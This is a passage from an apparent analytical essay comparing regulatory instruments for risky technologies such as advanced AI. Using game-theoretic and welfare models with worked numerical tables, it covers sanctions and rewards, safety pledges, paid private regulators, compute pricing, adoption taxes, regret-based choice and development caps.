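An institution can add 1 to the payoff of any type of cooperator. Paying both punishers and rewarders produces the most cooperation, while paying only plain cooperators produces no more than paying no one. This gives plain cooperators an advantage over the players who enforce cooperation. The payment is also too small to make cooperating more profitable on its own, because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against another defector. The simulation therefore does not show that a larger payment to plain cooperators would fail.

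If the institution punishes instead, targeting defectors is the only policy that reliably helps. Targeting punishers or rewarders removes players who cooperate and encourage others to do the same. Even when the institution punishes defectors, less than a third of the initial cooperation remains at the end of the run if peer incentives cost 0.6 and change the other player's payoff by 3. If they change it by only 1, cooperation disappears whichever type the institution punishes.

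Peer punishment increases cooperation the most in these simulations, but peer reward increases welfare more. The welfare result largely reflects how rewards and punishments are counted. Each act of punishment reduces total welfare by 3.6, because the punished player loses 3 and the punisher loses 0.6. Each act of reward adds 2.4, because the rewarded player gains 3 and the rewarder loses 0.6. Two rewarders who meet therefore create 4.8 by rewarding each other, which is more than the 4 they gain by cooperating instead of defecting. A company that praises or buys from a careful rival may create some value, but would rarely create that much.

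Experiments with people provide some support for measuring welfare separately from cooperation. In *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*, Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer (2016) ran cooperation games in a foraging society. Punishment and concern for one's image both raised cooperation, but average earnings rose significantly only when image alone was at stake. The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites some studies in which punishment works better than reward and others in which reward works better, partly because it leads to higher group payoffs. Experimenters usually fund rewards with money from outside the group, so these payoffs need the same adjustment for cost.

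### Costs that the models leave out

In the models, the regulator pays for each reward or punishment, but regulation has other costs. A careful developer may need lawyers and auditors to prove that it is careful. Their fees are separate from the cost of the precautions, which is already included in the developer's payoff and so should not be subtracted again.

Raising public money is also costly, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Suppose that raising 1 in taxes costs society 1.3, and that proving compliance costs each careful developer 0.2. In the example with 100 developers, cash rewards cost the government 200. Fines bring in 40 and cost 20 to impose, so the government can raise 20 less in taxes.

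| Costs included | Cash reward | Fine, revenue collected | Fine, revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's spending only | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Also proof of compliance | 24 | 44 | 4 |
| Also the cost of raising taxes | −36 | 50 | −2 |

The cash reward started out better than no regulation, at 40 against 30, but ends up far worse. The collected fine still beats no regulation by 20 if the regulator can tell which developers are careful without inspecting them. If it has to inspect all 100, the advantage disappears once an inspection costs more than about 0.15. The regulator must pay for inspections even when everyone complies and nobody is fined, so a fine always costs somewhat more than it appears to in the settled state.

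Regulators also make mistakes. Suppose the regulator fines 10 percent of careful developers and misses 10 percent of careless ones. With a fine of 2, a careful developer expects to pay 0.2 and a careless one 1.8, so being careful saves only 1.6. Keeping 80 developers careful would require a fine of 2.5. If the government collects the revenue, net welfare falls only from 50 to 49.7. If the revenue is lost, it falls from −2 to −35. Either way, eight careful developers pay 2.5 each for something they did not do, and net welfare does not measure this unfairness.

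If all developers try to be careful but 5 percent make mistakes, the regulator keeps imposing fines. *The competitive advantage of institutional reward* (Dong, Sasaki and Zhang, 2019) finds that such errors can change which incentive gives a group the highest payoff. A ranking of incentives that assumes perfect conduct may therefore change for a technology where careful developers still have accidents.

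Finally, developers may capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. A careless developer facing a fine of 2 would spend up to 2 to avoid it. If each of the 20 careless developers spends 1.5 on lobbying and escapes the fine, the lobbying uses up 30 and benefits no one else. The government saves the cost of imposing the fines but collects no revenue, and net welfare is 80 − 16 − 30 = 34, barely above the 30 with no regulation. Even 34 is optimistic, because carelessness now costs a developer 1.5 instead of 2, so fewer than 80 would remain careful.

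## Comparing regulatory instruments by their welfare effects

Besides fines and rewards, a government can back voluntary pledges, license private regulators, change the price of computing power or delay a technology's use. To compare these instruments fairly, an analyst has to assume the same technology and count the same people's welfare under each one. The analyst then works out how developers would behave under each instrument, subtracts the regulator's spending from the resulting welfare, and compares the total with welfare under no regulation and at the social optimum.

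The two laboratories from the first section show why each step matters. Going fast is worth 30 more to each laboratory than being careful. Suppose enforcing a fine costs the government 2 per laboratory, and resident inspectors, who can force a laboratory to be careful, cost 15 each. The fine itself is a transfer, so it cancels out.

| Regime | What the laboratories do | Combined payoff | Regulator's cost | Net welfare | Share of possible gain |
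|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Both fast | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| Fine of 20 | Both fast | 60 | 4 | 56 | −10% |
| Fine of 40 | Both careful | 100 | 4 | 96 | 90% |
| Resident inspectors | Both careful | 100 | 30 | 70 | 25% |
| Optimum | Both careful | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

An analyst who assumed that any fine makes laboratories careful would give the fine of 20 a score of 96. An analyst who ignored the regulator's cost would rank the inspectors equal to the fine of 40. Measured against the reference points, the inspectors are better than no regulation but achieve only a quarter of the possible gain. The reference points also depend on whose welfare is counted. If the users of an early medicine are included, no regulation scores 240 and the optimum 320, while the fine of 40 scores 196.

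### Slowing unsafe developers or speeding up safe ones

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* takes the short race in which developers imitate success and lets them sanction and reward each other. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

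The numbers are the same as before, except that customers no longer detect unsafe products. A developer earns 51 a round if all are safe and 77 × (1 − p) if all are unsafe, where p is the risk of a setback. The unsafe payoff is therefore 69.3 at a risk of 10 percent and 30.8 at 60 percent. Without incentives, the dilemma zone again covers risks from about 33 to 78 percent.

Suppose first that a sanction slows both developers by the same amount, a. From the paper's formulas, sanctioners prevail over unsafe developers in a race of many rounds when

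p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2a),

where s, the speed of an unsafe developer, is again 1.5.

| Speed each developer loses | Sanctioners prevail above a risk of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% |

A sanction that cuts each developer's speed by 1.5 stops both, so neither wins the prize, and the threat of this is enough to make safe conduct prevail throughout the dilemma zone. With smaller sanctions, the unsafe developer still finishes first but takes longer. If each loses 1 unit of speed, it needs about 198 rounds instead of 67, and the prize is worth about 51 a round instead of 150. The deterrent effect of smaller sanctions therefore depends on averaging payoffs over rounds. If developers compared their total winnings from each race, slowing both equally would deter hardly anyone unless it stopped the race.

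A sanction that slows the safe developer much less than its rival can change who wins. If it reduces the safe developer's speed by 0.3 and the unsafe developer's by 1, their speeds become 0.7 and 0.5. The safe developer then wins the prize, worth about 70 a round, and safe developers who sanction earn more than unsafe developers in an evenly split population, even if the risk is zero.

Over-regulation arises because developers can be worse off when everyone is safe. At a risk of 10 percent, each developer earns 18.3 less per round when the whole population is safe than when it is unsafe. When sanctions take little from the developers who impose them and strongly affect their targets, they reduce unsafe development at low risk in the paper's simulations. They don't eliminate it, because a developer that is safe but never sanctions anyone does just as well among safe rivals. The population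 can drift towards such developers, and unsafe ones can then take over again.

Rewards work differently. If a reward adds g to a safe rival's speed and costs the giver k, developers who give rewards prevail over unsafe ones when

p > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s).

With g at 3 and k at 1.5, the threshold falls from 78 to 44 percent. Developers who reward others for safety help safe development spread by displacing unsafe developers. But they remain rare, because safe developers who accept rewards without giving any do better and replace them. When risk is low, unsafe developers then replace these safe developers, so rewards do not cause over-regulation.

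In the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe development at least as well as rewards do, except when rewards are both expensive and very effective. The paper therefore recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

That advice is based on how often developers are unsafe, but a welfare comparison would have to account for how rewards speed up development. Two developers who give each other the reward above would move at a speed of 2.5 and earn 126 a round each, compared with 51 when both are safe without rewards. If safe developers can help each other that much, 51 is no longer the optimum. Comparing rewards with sanctions is fair only if developers could give that help under both regimes.

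### Pledges with penalties for breaking them

A government that penalises all unsafe development can avoid over-regulation only if it knows the risk in advance. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers decide whether the penalty applies to them. Before a race, each developer can offer to pledge safe conduct, and the pledge takes effect only if its rival offers too. A developer who breaks the pledge is penalised with a loss of speed, but one who never pledged can be unsafe without penalty.

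A developer who offers a pledge and gets no pledge in return also goes unsafe, and this changes the incentives. In the original race, a safe developer who met an unsafe one earned almost nothing. Here it earns 77 × (1 − p), the same as its rival. In a population split evenly between developers who pledge and keep their word and those who openly refuse, the first group does better when

51 + 77(1 − p) > 2 × 77(1 − p),

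which means a risk above about 34 percent. This is also the point at which developers start to earn more if everyone is safe. If pledging costs nothing and nobody cheats, the dilemma zone disappears.

The table compares pledges with a penalty on all unsafe conduct. In both regimes, an outside institution cuts a violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The figures follow from the model's payoffs, assuming that all developers settle on the prevailing behaviour. They exclude the costs of pledging and enforcement.

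| Risk | No regulation | Penalty on all unsafe conduct | Penalty on broken pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.3 | 51 | 69.3 |
| 60% | 30.8 | 51 | 51 |
| 90% | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Penalising broken pledges does as well as the better of the other two regimes at every risk level shown. At 10 percent risk, developers refuse to pledge, and they go fast. At 60 percent, they pledge because each values its rival's pledge more than its own freedom to be unsafe.

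Han and colleagues find a similar pattern in their simulations, whether the penalty comes from an institution or from the rival that kept its pledge. At low risk, the most common developers are those who openly take risks. At intermediate risk, the most common are those who pledge and punish cheats. At high risk, most developers act safely without pledging.

The result depends on enforcement. If breaking a pledge has no penalty, a developer can promise to be safe, race ahead of a rival who believes the promise and take the whole prize. Keeping the pledge then prevails only when the risk is above 78 percent, the same threshold as for safety in the original race. At a risk of 60 percent, every developer could sign and each would still earn 30.8. Weak enforcement helps only partly. If punishing a cheat slows both developers by 1, those who keep their word prevail over cheats only above 60 percent.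 Between 34 and 60 percent, honest pledging does better than openly refusing but worse than cheating.

Han and colleagues suggest damaging the reputation of anyone who breaks a pledge as one way to enforce it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models a similar penalty, in which users lose trust in developers when the media report their misconduct. This coverage can lead developers to make safe products without government enforcement. It fails if the information is unreliable, or if following the media or developing safely costs too much.

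Pledges also leave the choice to developers, who gain from speed. Developers refuse to pledge when the risk to themselves is low, even if the risk to the public is high. Han and colleagues define their zones by developers' payoffs alone, so these refusals do not count as a loss. They leave the institution's spending to later work.

### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

A government may also lack the expertise to detect unsafe development. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who compete to provide it. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how the government should pay those regulators if it cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

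Each regulator first chooses whether to be high or low quality. High quality costs 1 more per company and detects unsafe development 60 percent of the time, while low quality never detects it. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face, and may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a high-quality regulator. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. With 60 percent detection, a safe company racing an unsafe one earns about 39 a round on average, compared with almost nothing without detection.

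Bova and colleagues compare two ways to pay regulators. A regulator earns a bounty only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a vigilant incentive, every regulator gets the payment but has to return it if the government finds unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn the following profits.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
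|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator makes companies act safely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1. Regulators then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. In the paper's simulations, bounties have almost no effect on how regulators or companies behave, so they leave welfare unchanged.

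The vigilant incentive makes high-quality regulation profitable in the case that matters most, where companies adjust to the regulator they face. It does not work when companies are safe whatever regulators do, because a low-quality regulator then earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2. Regulators become complacent, and some unsafe development returns.

The payment must exceed 1 to cover the extra cost of quality, and welfare jumps at that point, but a larger payment is not always better. The −0.57 in the table assumes that a regulator keeps the payment only if it catches both unsafe companies in a race, which happens 36 percent of the time. Once the payment passes about 2.8, high quality is profitable for regulators even when it deters nobody. They then over-regulate by continuing to slow companies down when risk is low.

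Welfare in this model is the sum of the companies' payoffs, so it leaves out what the government pays. If the payments are on the same scale as the payoffs, including them would make little difference in the dilemma zone, where making everyone safe can be worth 20 a round to each company. The model also leaves out the cost of finding out what regulators missed, which is a more serious omission. The government can take back a payment only if it can monitor AI companies itself, and private regulators were hired partly because it couldn't.

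Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that regulates directly and detects unsafe companies at the same rate. Direct regulation eliminates the dilemma zone. It also slows companies when risk is low, because the government never stops investing in detection, whereas private regulators mostly stop when they cannot deter anyone. Bova and colleagues conclude that the market handles uncertainty better.

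The size of the improvement depends on which risks are likely. To calculate expected welfare, the paper gives equal probability to every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every risk from 0 to 100 percent. By the thresholds for a race without regulation, about 60 percent of these cases lie in the innovation zone, where developers earn more by going fast, and 27 percent lie in the dilemma zone. A regulator that always enforces safety will therefore do badly on average. If a disaster also harms outsiders, for instance by an amount equal to 20 percent of the benefit of having the technology early, regulatory markets raise welfare in many more cases. Companies behave as before, but over-regulation becomes a smaller concern.

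In a revised version of the paper, Bova et al. (2024) reported that the payments help less when there are about 10 AI companies instead of 50, but that having only 10 regulators makes no difference. Few companies develop the most advanced AI, so the original figures may be too optimistic in their case.

The model also matches companies with regulators, so no company can choose a lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises recent American proposals for letting developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five such organisations, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire them. The essay recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudged a developer's risk would lose its own money. Vigilant payments could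 offset part of the conflict of interest, but only if they were worth more to a regulator than the clients it would lose by being strict.

### Changing the price of computing power

Developers need computing power, or compute, for both safety and performance, so a government can influence them through its price. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys compute and divides it between the two. Better performance raises its chance of winning. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

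A × (compute spent on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ),

and its performance is B × (compute spent on performance)^β. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets better.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 against causing a disaster, or a 10 percent chance of causing one. If cheaper compute leads the developer to double its spending on both tasks, those odds change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ).

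| θ | Odds of avoiding disaster | Chance of causing a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.7 to 1 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 7.6 to 1 | 11.7% |

The paper finds the same pattern when developers choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it. For identical developers, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. A tax on compute could therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on whether safety work keeps up with performance as developers scale up. The paper checks this and its other claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but does not prove them in general.

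Subsidising one developer can also help or harm, depending on the size of the discount. A large enough discount makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the favoured developer no longer has serious rivals and can spend freely on safety. This resembles consolidating the industry into one firm. A smaller discount can make matters worse unless θ is low, since it may speed up the favoured developer without ending the race. The result for large discounts requires a fixed prize. If better performance were valuable in itself, the leader would have a reason to keep trading safety for performance.

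When a government can afford only a modest discount, helping the more productive developer is often safer than helping the one behind. A wider lead eases the pressure on the leader to cut corners, whereas helping the follower makes the race closer. The reverse is true if θ is low and either developer can cause the disaster, because a follower who falls further behind then cuts corners. If θ is very high, giving no discount can be the safest option.

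Giving the discount to the more careful developer does not reliably make the outcome safer. If one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does, the outcome is safer under many of the conditions tested when the less careful rival gets the discount. The rival gains a lead that lets it take more precautions, and the careful developer is reluctant to take risks to catch up. If the careful developer gets the discount instead, its rival takes fewer precautions to keep up.

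These results all concern the chance of disaster, so they don't show whether a subsidy raises welfare. For example, suppose the prize is worth 1, each of two developers loses 1 in a disaster, and a discount on compute lowers the chance of disaster from 20 to 15 percent. The developers' combined expected payoff before paying for compute rises by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. If the extra compute they use costs 0.2 to supply, the total welfare of the developers, the supplier and the government falls by 0.05, even though the technology is safer.

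*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same research, suggests that changing prices alone is not especially promising. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because developers could not get it just by spending more on speed.

### Taxing or delaying use

The instruments discussed so far act on the race to develop a technology, but a government can also control how quickly the economy adopts it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

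Social welfare is the expected value of everything the economy produces minus the damage, discounted over time. In the paper's main example, the discount rate is 4 percent a year, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the two technologies start out equally productive. There is a 20 percent chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology by then cannot switch away from it. The damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces.

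A planner should let a sector adopt the new technology when this year's extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N/(ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the sector's output under the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. μ is the chance that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which harm would appear if the technology is harmful, and η is the chance of being stuck. Damage is δ times output.

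Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so μ falls from 20 percent to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The planner therefore introduces the technology first in the sectors where damage would be lowest and adds others as confidence grows.

Firms use the same rule but count only the damage they would bear themselves. In one of the paper's examples, this private damage is the square root of the social damage, so a firm in a sector with damage of 4 counts 2. Solving the rule for two growth rates of the new technology gives the share of sectors that have adopted it if no disaster has occurred.

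| Years | Planner, 2.6% growth | Firms, 2.6% growth | Planner, 3.8% growth | Firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

Surprisingly, the planner eventually adopts the technology more slowly if it improves faster. Damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement increases the yearly damage in a sector that cannot stop using it. Permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6 percent has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. At 3.8 percent growth, the present value is 500. Delaying adoption matters less in comparison because most of the benefits are far in the future.

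This holds only when the damage is at least as large as the sector's output. If the damage is smaller, the planner adopts a faster-growing technology sooner. The result also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however little it uses the technology. If people can discover some harms only through use, they learn less by waiting, and it may be better to experiment in a few sectors.

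Firms adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the damage. A tax can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the firm leaves out:

tax = μλη × (δ − γ) × N/(ρ − g_N),

where γ is the damage the firm counts. Suppose that social media companies would do damage of 4 but bear only 1 themselves, while hospitals would do damage of 2 and bear 1.5. With the new technology growing at 2.6 percent a year, the rule gives these dates, assuming no disaster comes first.

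| Sector | Planner adopts | Firms adopt without a tax | Correct tax at the start, as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Year 40 | Year 18 | 107% |
| Hospitals | Year 29 | Year 24 | 18% |

By year 40, the correct tax on social media has fallen to about 18 percent of output. The government can restore the optimum exactly with separate taxes for each sector.

A single tax for all sectors can't restore the optimum here. It delays every sector, but the one that bears less of its own damage still adopts first. Any tax high enough to delay social media until year 40 would delay hospitals even longer. A single tax restores the optimum only if the sectors that do the most damage also bear the most of it.

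Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox for the other cases. Firms in low-damage sectors can use the technology freely, and the government bans it elsewhere until a set date. In the example, banning the technology in social media until year 40 would correct the larger error, but hospitals would still adopt it five years early. Adding a tax that ended in year 29 would correct the hospitals' timing too. They prove that some sandbox always improves on no regulation when firms in every sector ignore part of the damage and sectors differ only in how much damage they cause and bear.

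The government needs to know roughly how much damage each sector could do, and the model does not subtract the cost of finding out. The model also has no race, since each sector has one firm, and adoption is too fast only because firms ignore damage to others. In a race, firms would also hurry to take business from rivals, so a tax equal to the damage they ignore might be too small.

### Comparing results across studies

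The table sets out what each paper measures. The last column gives its result by that measure.

| Study | Instrument | Measure | Who counts | Regulatory cost subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* | Sanctions and rewards between developers | Share of developers who are unsafe, judged by which conduct gives the higher average payoff | Developers | There is no regulator, but developers pay in lost speed | Sanctions usually work better in the dilemma zone; only sanctions over-regulate at low risk |
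| Han and colleagues | Pledges with penalties | The same | Developers | Institution's cost left out | Less unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone without over-regulation, if enforcement is effective |
| Bova and colleagues | Payments to private regulators | Sum of payoffs | AI companies, with outside harm added in one version | No | Vigilant payments raise welfare in the dilemma zone; bounties have almost no effect |
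| *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* | Compute prices and subsidies | Chance of avoiding disaster | Nobody's payoff | No | Higher prices reduce risk only if θ > α/β; small subsidies can increase it |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Taxes and limits on use | Discounted output minus damage | Everyone, as one representative household | No | Sector taxes restore the optimum; a single tax does so only in some cases |

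The last column does not show which instrument is best, because a fall in the share of unsafe developers, a rise in payoff per round and a lower chance of disaster have no common unit. Even when two instruments act on the same race, their ranking can depend on the measure. At a risk of 30 percent, developers in the pledge model refuse to pledge and earn 53.9 each, while under a penalty on all unsafe conduct they all act safely and earn 51 each. Suppose that setbacks harm outsiders half as much as they harm developers, and that enforcing the general penalty costs 10 per developer.

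| Measure | Penalty on all unsafe conduct | Penalty on broken pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers who are safe | 100% | 0% |
| Developers' payoff | 51 | 53.9 |
| The same, minus outsiders' losses | 51 | 42.4 |
| The same, minus enforcement costs | 41 | 42.4 |

The better regime changes at every row. The pledges cost nothing to enforce here only because nobody makes one.

The papers are more useful for comparing instruments within the same model, such as sanctions with rewards, or a single tax with a sandbox. To compare a tax with a pledge, an analyst would have to either add rivals to Acemoglu and Lensman's economy or add outsiders and a tax to Han and colleagues' race, then recalculate everyone's behaviour under each instrument.

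## Testing whether the ranking survives uncertain numbers

The comparisons so far assume that the risk of a disaster, the speed gained by unsafe work and the length of the race are known. A regulator usually has to choose before anyone can measure them. In the short race where developers imitate success, a safety mandate gives each developer a payoff of 51 per round whatever the risk. Without regulation, each gets 30.6 if the risk of a disaster is 60 percent and 68.85 if it is 10 percent.

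### Expected welfare and regret

Suppose the regulator knows that the risk is either 10 or 60 percent, and let q be the probability that it is 60. The expected welfare of no regulation is 30.6q + 68.85(1 − q). This falls below 51 when q is above 17.85/38.25, or about 47 percent. The regulator therefore only needs to judge whether q is above or below that threshold.

A regulator who won't make even that judgment can compare regrets. A choice's regret in a given case is the welfare lost by not making the best choice for that case. At a risk of 10 percent, the mandate's regret is 68.85 − 51 = 17.85. At 60 percent, the regret of no regulation is 51 − 30.6 = 20.4. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the mandate. The table shows how enforcement costs change both answers.

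| Enforcement cost per developer per round | Mandate's largest regret | Largest regret of no regulation | Mandate has higher expected welfare if q is above | Minimax regret favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.85 | 20.4 | 47% | Mandate |
| About 1.3 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 50% | Neither |
| 5 | 22.85 | 15.4 | 60% | No regulation |

With two options and two cases, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as treating the cases as equally likely, so a regulator who uses it to avoid guessing a probability is in effect assuming a 50 percent chance for each case.

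Another rule, maximin applied to cases instead of people, ranks options by the lowest welfare each could produce. At an enforcement cost of 5, it still favours the mandate, because the lowest welfare is 46 with the mandate and 30.6 without it. The mandate stays ahead until enforcement costs 20.4. Two cautious regulators with the same figures can therefore disagree if one is more worried about a bad outcome than about making the wrong choice.

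Regret also depends on which cases the regulator lists. If the mandate costs 5, adding a risk of 75 percent raises the largest regret of no regulation to 26.9, which puts the mandate ahead. Adding a risk of zero as well raises the mandate's largest regret to 30.5 and puts it behind again. Both reversals happen without any evidence that the added risks are likely. Expected welfare is less sensitive to extreme cases if the regulator gives them little weight. If every risk from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, welfare without regulation averages about 47.7, so the mandate is worthwhile if it costs less than about 3.3.

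### Unknown speed and race length

Suppose the regulator is also unsure how much speed developers gain by being unsafe. The table shows each developer's payoff with no regulation, for two levels of risk and two speeds. A free mandate still yields 51 in every case.

| Risk of a setback | Unsafe developers 1.5 times as fast | Unsafe developers 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.85 | 136.35 |
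| 80% | 51 | 30.3 |

If all four cases are equally likely, having no regulation averages 71.6, well above the mandate. But speed and risk may go together, for instance because developers gain speed by skipping tests that would have caught a fault. If the only possible cases are a small speed gain with low risk and a large speed gain with high risk, each equally likely, having no regulation averages 49.6, below the mandate. The regulator's separate estimates of speed and risk are the same in both calculations, so an analyst who varies one number at a time would miss this reversal.

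When the length of the race is uncertain, the verdict on a mandate can depend on whether welfare is counted per round or per race. At a risk of 60 percent, a mandate that imposes a burden of 0.1 a round raises welfare by 20.3 a round in a race of 100 rounds. In a race of a million rounds, developers are already safe in Han and colleagues' model, so the mandate lowers welfare by 0.1 a round. If welfare is counted per round, the mandate is worthwhile unless the long race is more than 99.5 percent likely. If it is counted per race, the mandate gains 2,030 in the short race and loses 100,000 in the long one, so a 2 percent chance of the long race is enough to reject it.

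A mandate that expires after 100 rounds avoids most of this problem. If the race is still going by then, the regulator knows it is a long one, has lost only 10, and can let the mandate lapse. But if the regulator had chosen not to regulate the short race, it would be too late to reverse that decision.

The regulator could also study the risk before choosing. With enforcement at 5 and equal chances that the risk is 10 or 60 percent, the best choice without knowing the risk is no regulation, which gives an expected welfare of 49.7. A regulator who learned the risk first would use the mandate only when the risk was high, and would expect 57.4. A study that revealed the risk would therefore be worth up to 7.7 per developer per round, minus any losses while waiting for it.

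### A cap that works whatever the developer learns

Developers often learn about a technology's dangers before regulators do, and they may have little reason to report them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy that gives the regulator the highest guaranteed expected payoff, whatever the developer might learn. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and one developer decides how far to take it while privately learning which it is. The best policy combines a fixed tax on taking part with a hard cap on the scale of development.

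To see why the cap matters, suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and the developer can take it to any scale L. If it is safe, the developer and the public each gain 8L. If it is harmful, the developer loses L² and the public loses 3L². A developer that learns nothing about whether it is safe maximises its expected gain, 4L − 0.5L², by choosing a scale of 4. At that scale, the public has an expected loss of 8.

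Suppose the developer runs a test. The developer either learns that the technology is harmful and never starts, or becomes 90 percent sure that it is safe and goes to a scale of 36. The last two columns of the table give the public's expected payoff, averaged over both test results and including any tax.

| What the developer learns | Scale after good news, without regulation | Public's payoff without regulation | Public's payoff with the tax and cap |
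|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −8 | 8 |
| Good news makes it 90% sure | 36 | −72 | 13.3 |
| Good news makes it 99% sure | 396 | −792 | 13.9 |

Without regulation, better information makes the public worse off. Good news makes the developer confident enough to scale up much further, and at that scale the remaining chance of harm outweighs the public's gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, and find that the losses it causes can grow without limit as the possible scale grows. They expect it to be common with technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because each year without a disaster makes a developer more confident.

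To find the cap, the regulator adds the developer's and the public's expected payoffs using what it knows at the start. The sum is 8L − 2L², where L is the scale, and it is highest at L = 2. The tax is 6, which is all the developer would expect to gain at that scale without learning anything. Learning more can only make taking part more attractive, so the developer always pays the tax.

Below the cap, the tax does not rise with scale, so it does not affect when the developer stops. If the developer gets bad enough news to stop early, the public, which has more to lose, also benefits from stopping. A tax on each additional unit of development could make the developer stop when the public would prefer it to continue.

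If good news really made the developer 99 percent sure, the public would want a scale of 132, but the cap that provides this guarantee would hold it at 2. The regulator cannot relax the cap only for developers with strong evidence, because developers with weaker evidence would claim to have strong evidence too. A regulator who cared about regret instead of the worst case might therefore prefer a looser cap.

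The cap also depends on the regulator's initial estimate of the danger. In this case, the cap is 0.5 if the regulator puts the chance that the technology is safe at 20 percent, 2 at 50 percent and 18 at 90 percent. The policy therefore protects against the regulator not knowing what the developer will learn, but the regulator will still set the wrong cap if its initial estimate is wrong.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that development is irreversible and that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. They show that a fixed tax with a hard cap remains best even if the regulator is also unsure of the developer's payoffs. A regulator that learns over time should move the cap as its beliefs change. But their model has only one developer, so the result does not show how a regulator should divide a cap among rivals.

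### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Some dangers of a technology become visible only when it is in wide use, while others emerge with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from scaling up, which cannot be undone, and from waiting, which adds no danger but postpones the benefits.

For example, suppose a firm can put up to 10 units of a technology into use over two years and cannot withdraw any unit later. Each unit yields a benefit of 4 a year if the technology is safe and causes harm of 6 a year if it is not, with no discounting. There is a 70 percent chance that the technology is safe, so one unit is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 a year on average. The best plan depends on how people find out whether the technology is safe.

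| When the truth becomes known | Best plan | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 units at once | 20 |
| After a year, even if nobody uses it | None in year 1, then 10 if safe | 28 |
| As soon as one unit is in use | One unit, then 10 at once if safe | 52.4 |
| A year after one unit comes into use | One unit in year 1, then 10 if safe | 27.2 |

Two of these plans include a trial, but only one allows immediate expansion when the trial begins well. A regulator who knows that side effects take a year to appear should keep the technology at one unit for that year, even if early results are good.

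The speed limit in the paper is the plan the regulator would follow if it controlled the technology itself and used only its own information. The firm may go slower but not faster, and pays no tax below the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that expected social welfare is then at least as high as under the regulator's direct control, whatever else the firm knows, and no other policy guarantees more.

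Suppose the truth comes out after a year even if nobody uses the technology, and the firm counts only 2 of the 6 in harm. Using all 10 units immediately would be worth 44 to the firm, against 28 from waiting, so without a limit it would not wait. Society would then get 20 instead of the 28 from waiting. A limit of zero in the first year prevents this loss. If the firm stays below a later limit because it has learned something bad, society also benefits, since it would suffer more of the harm than the firm counts.

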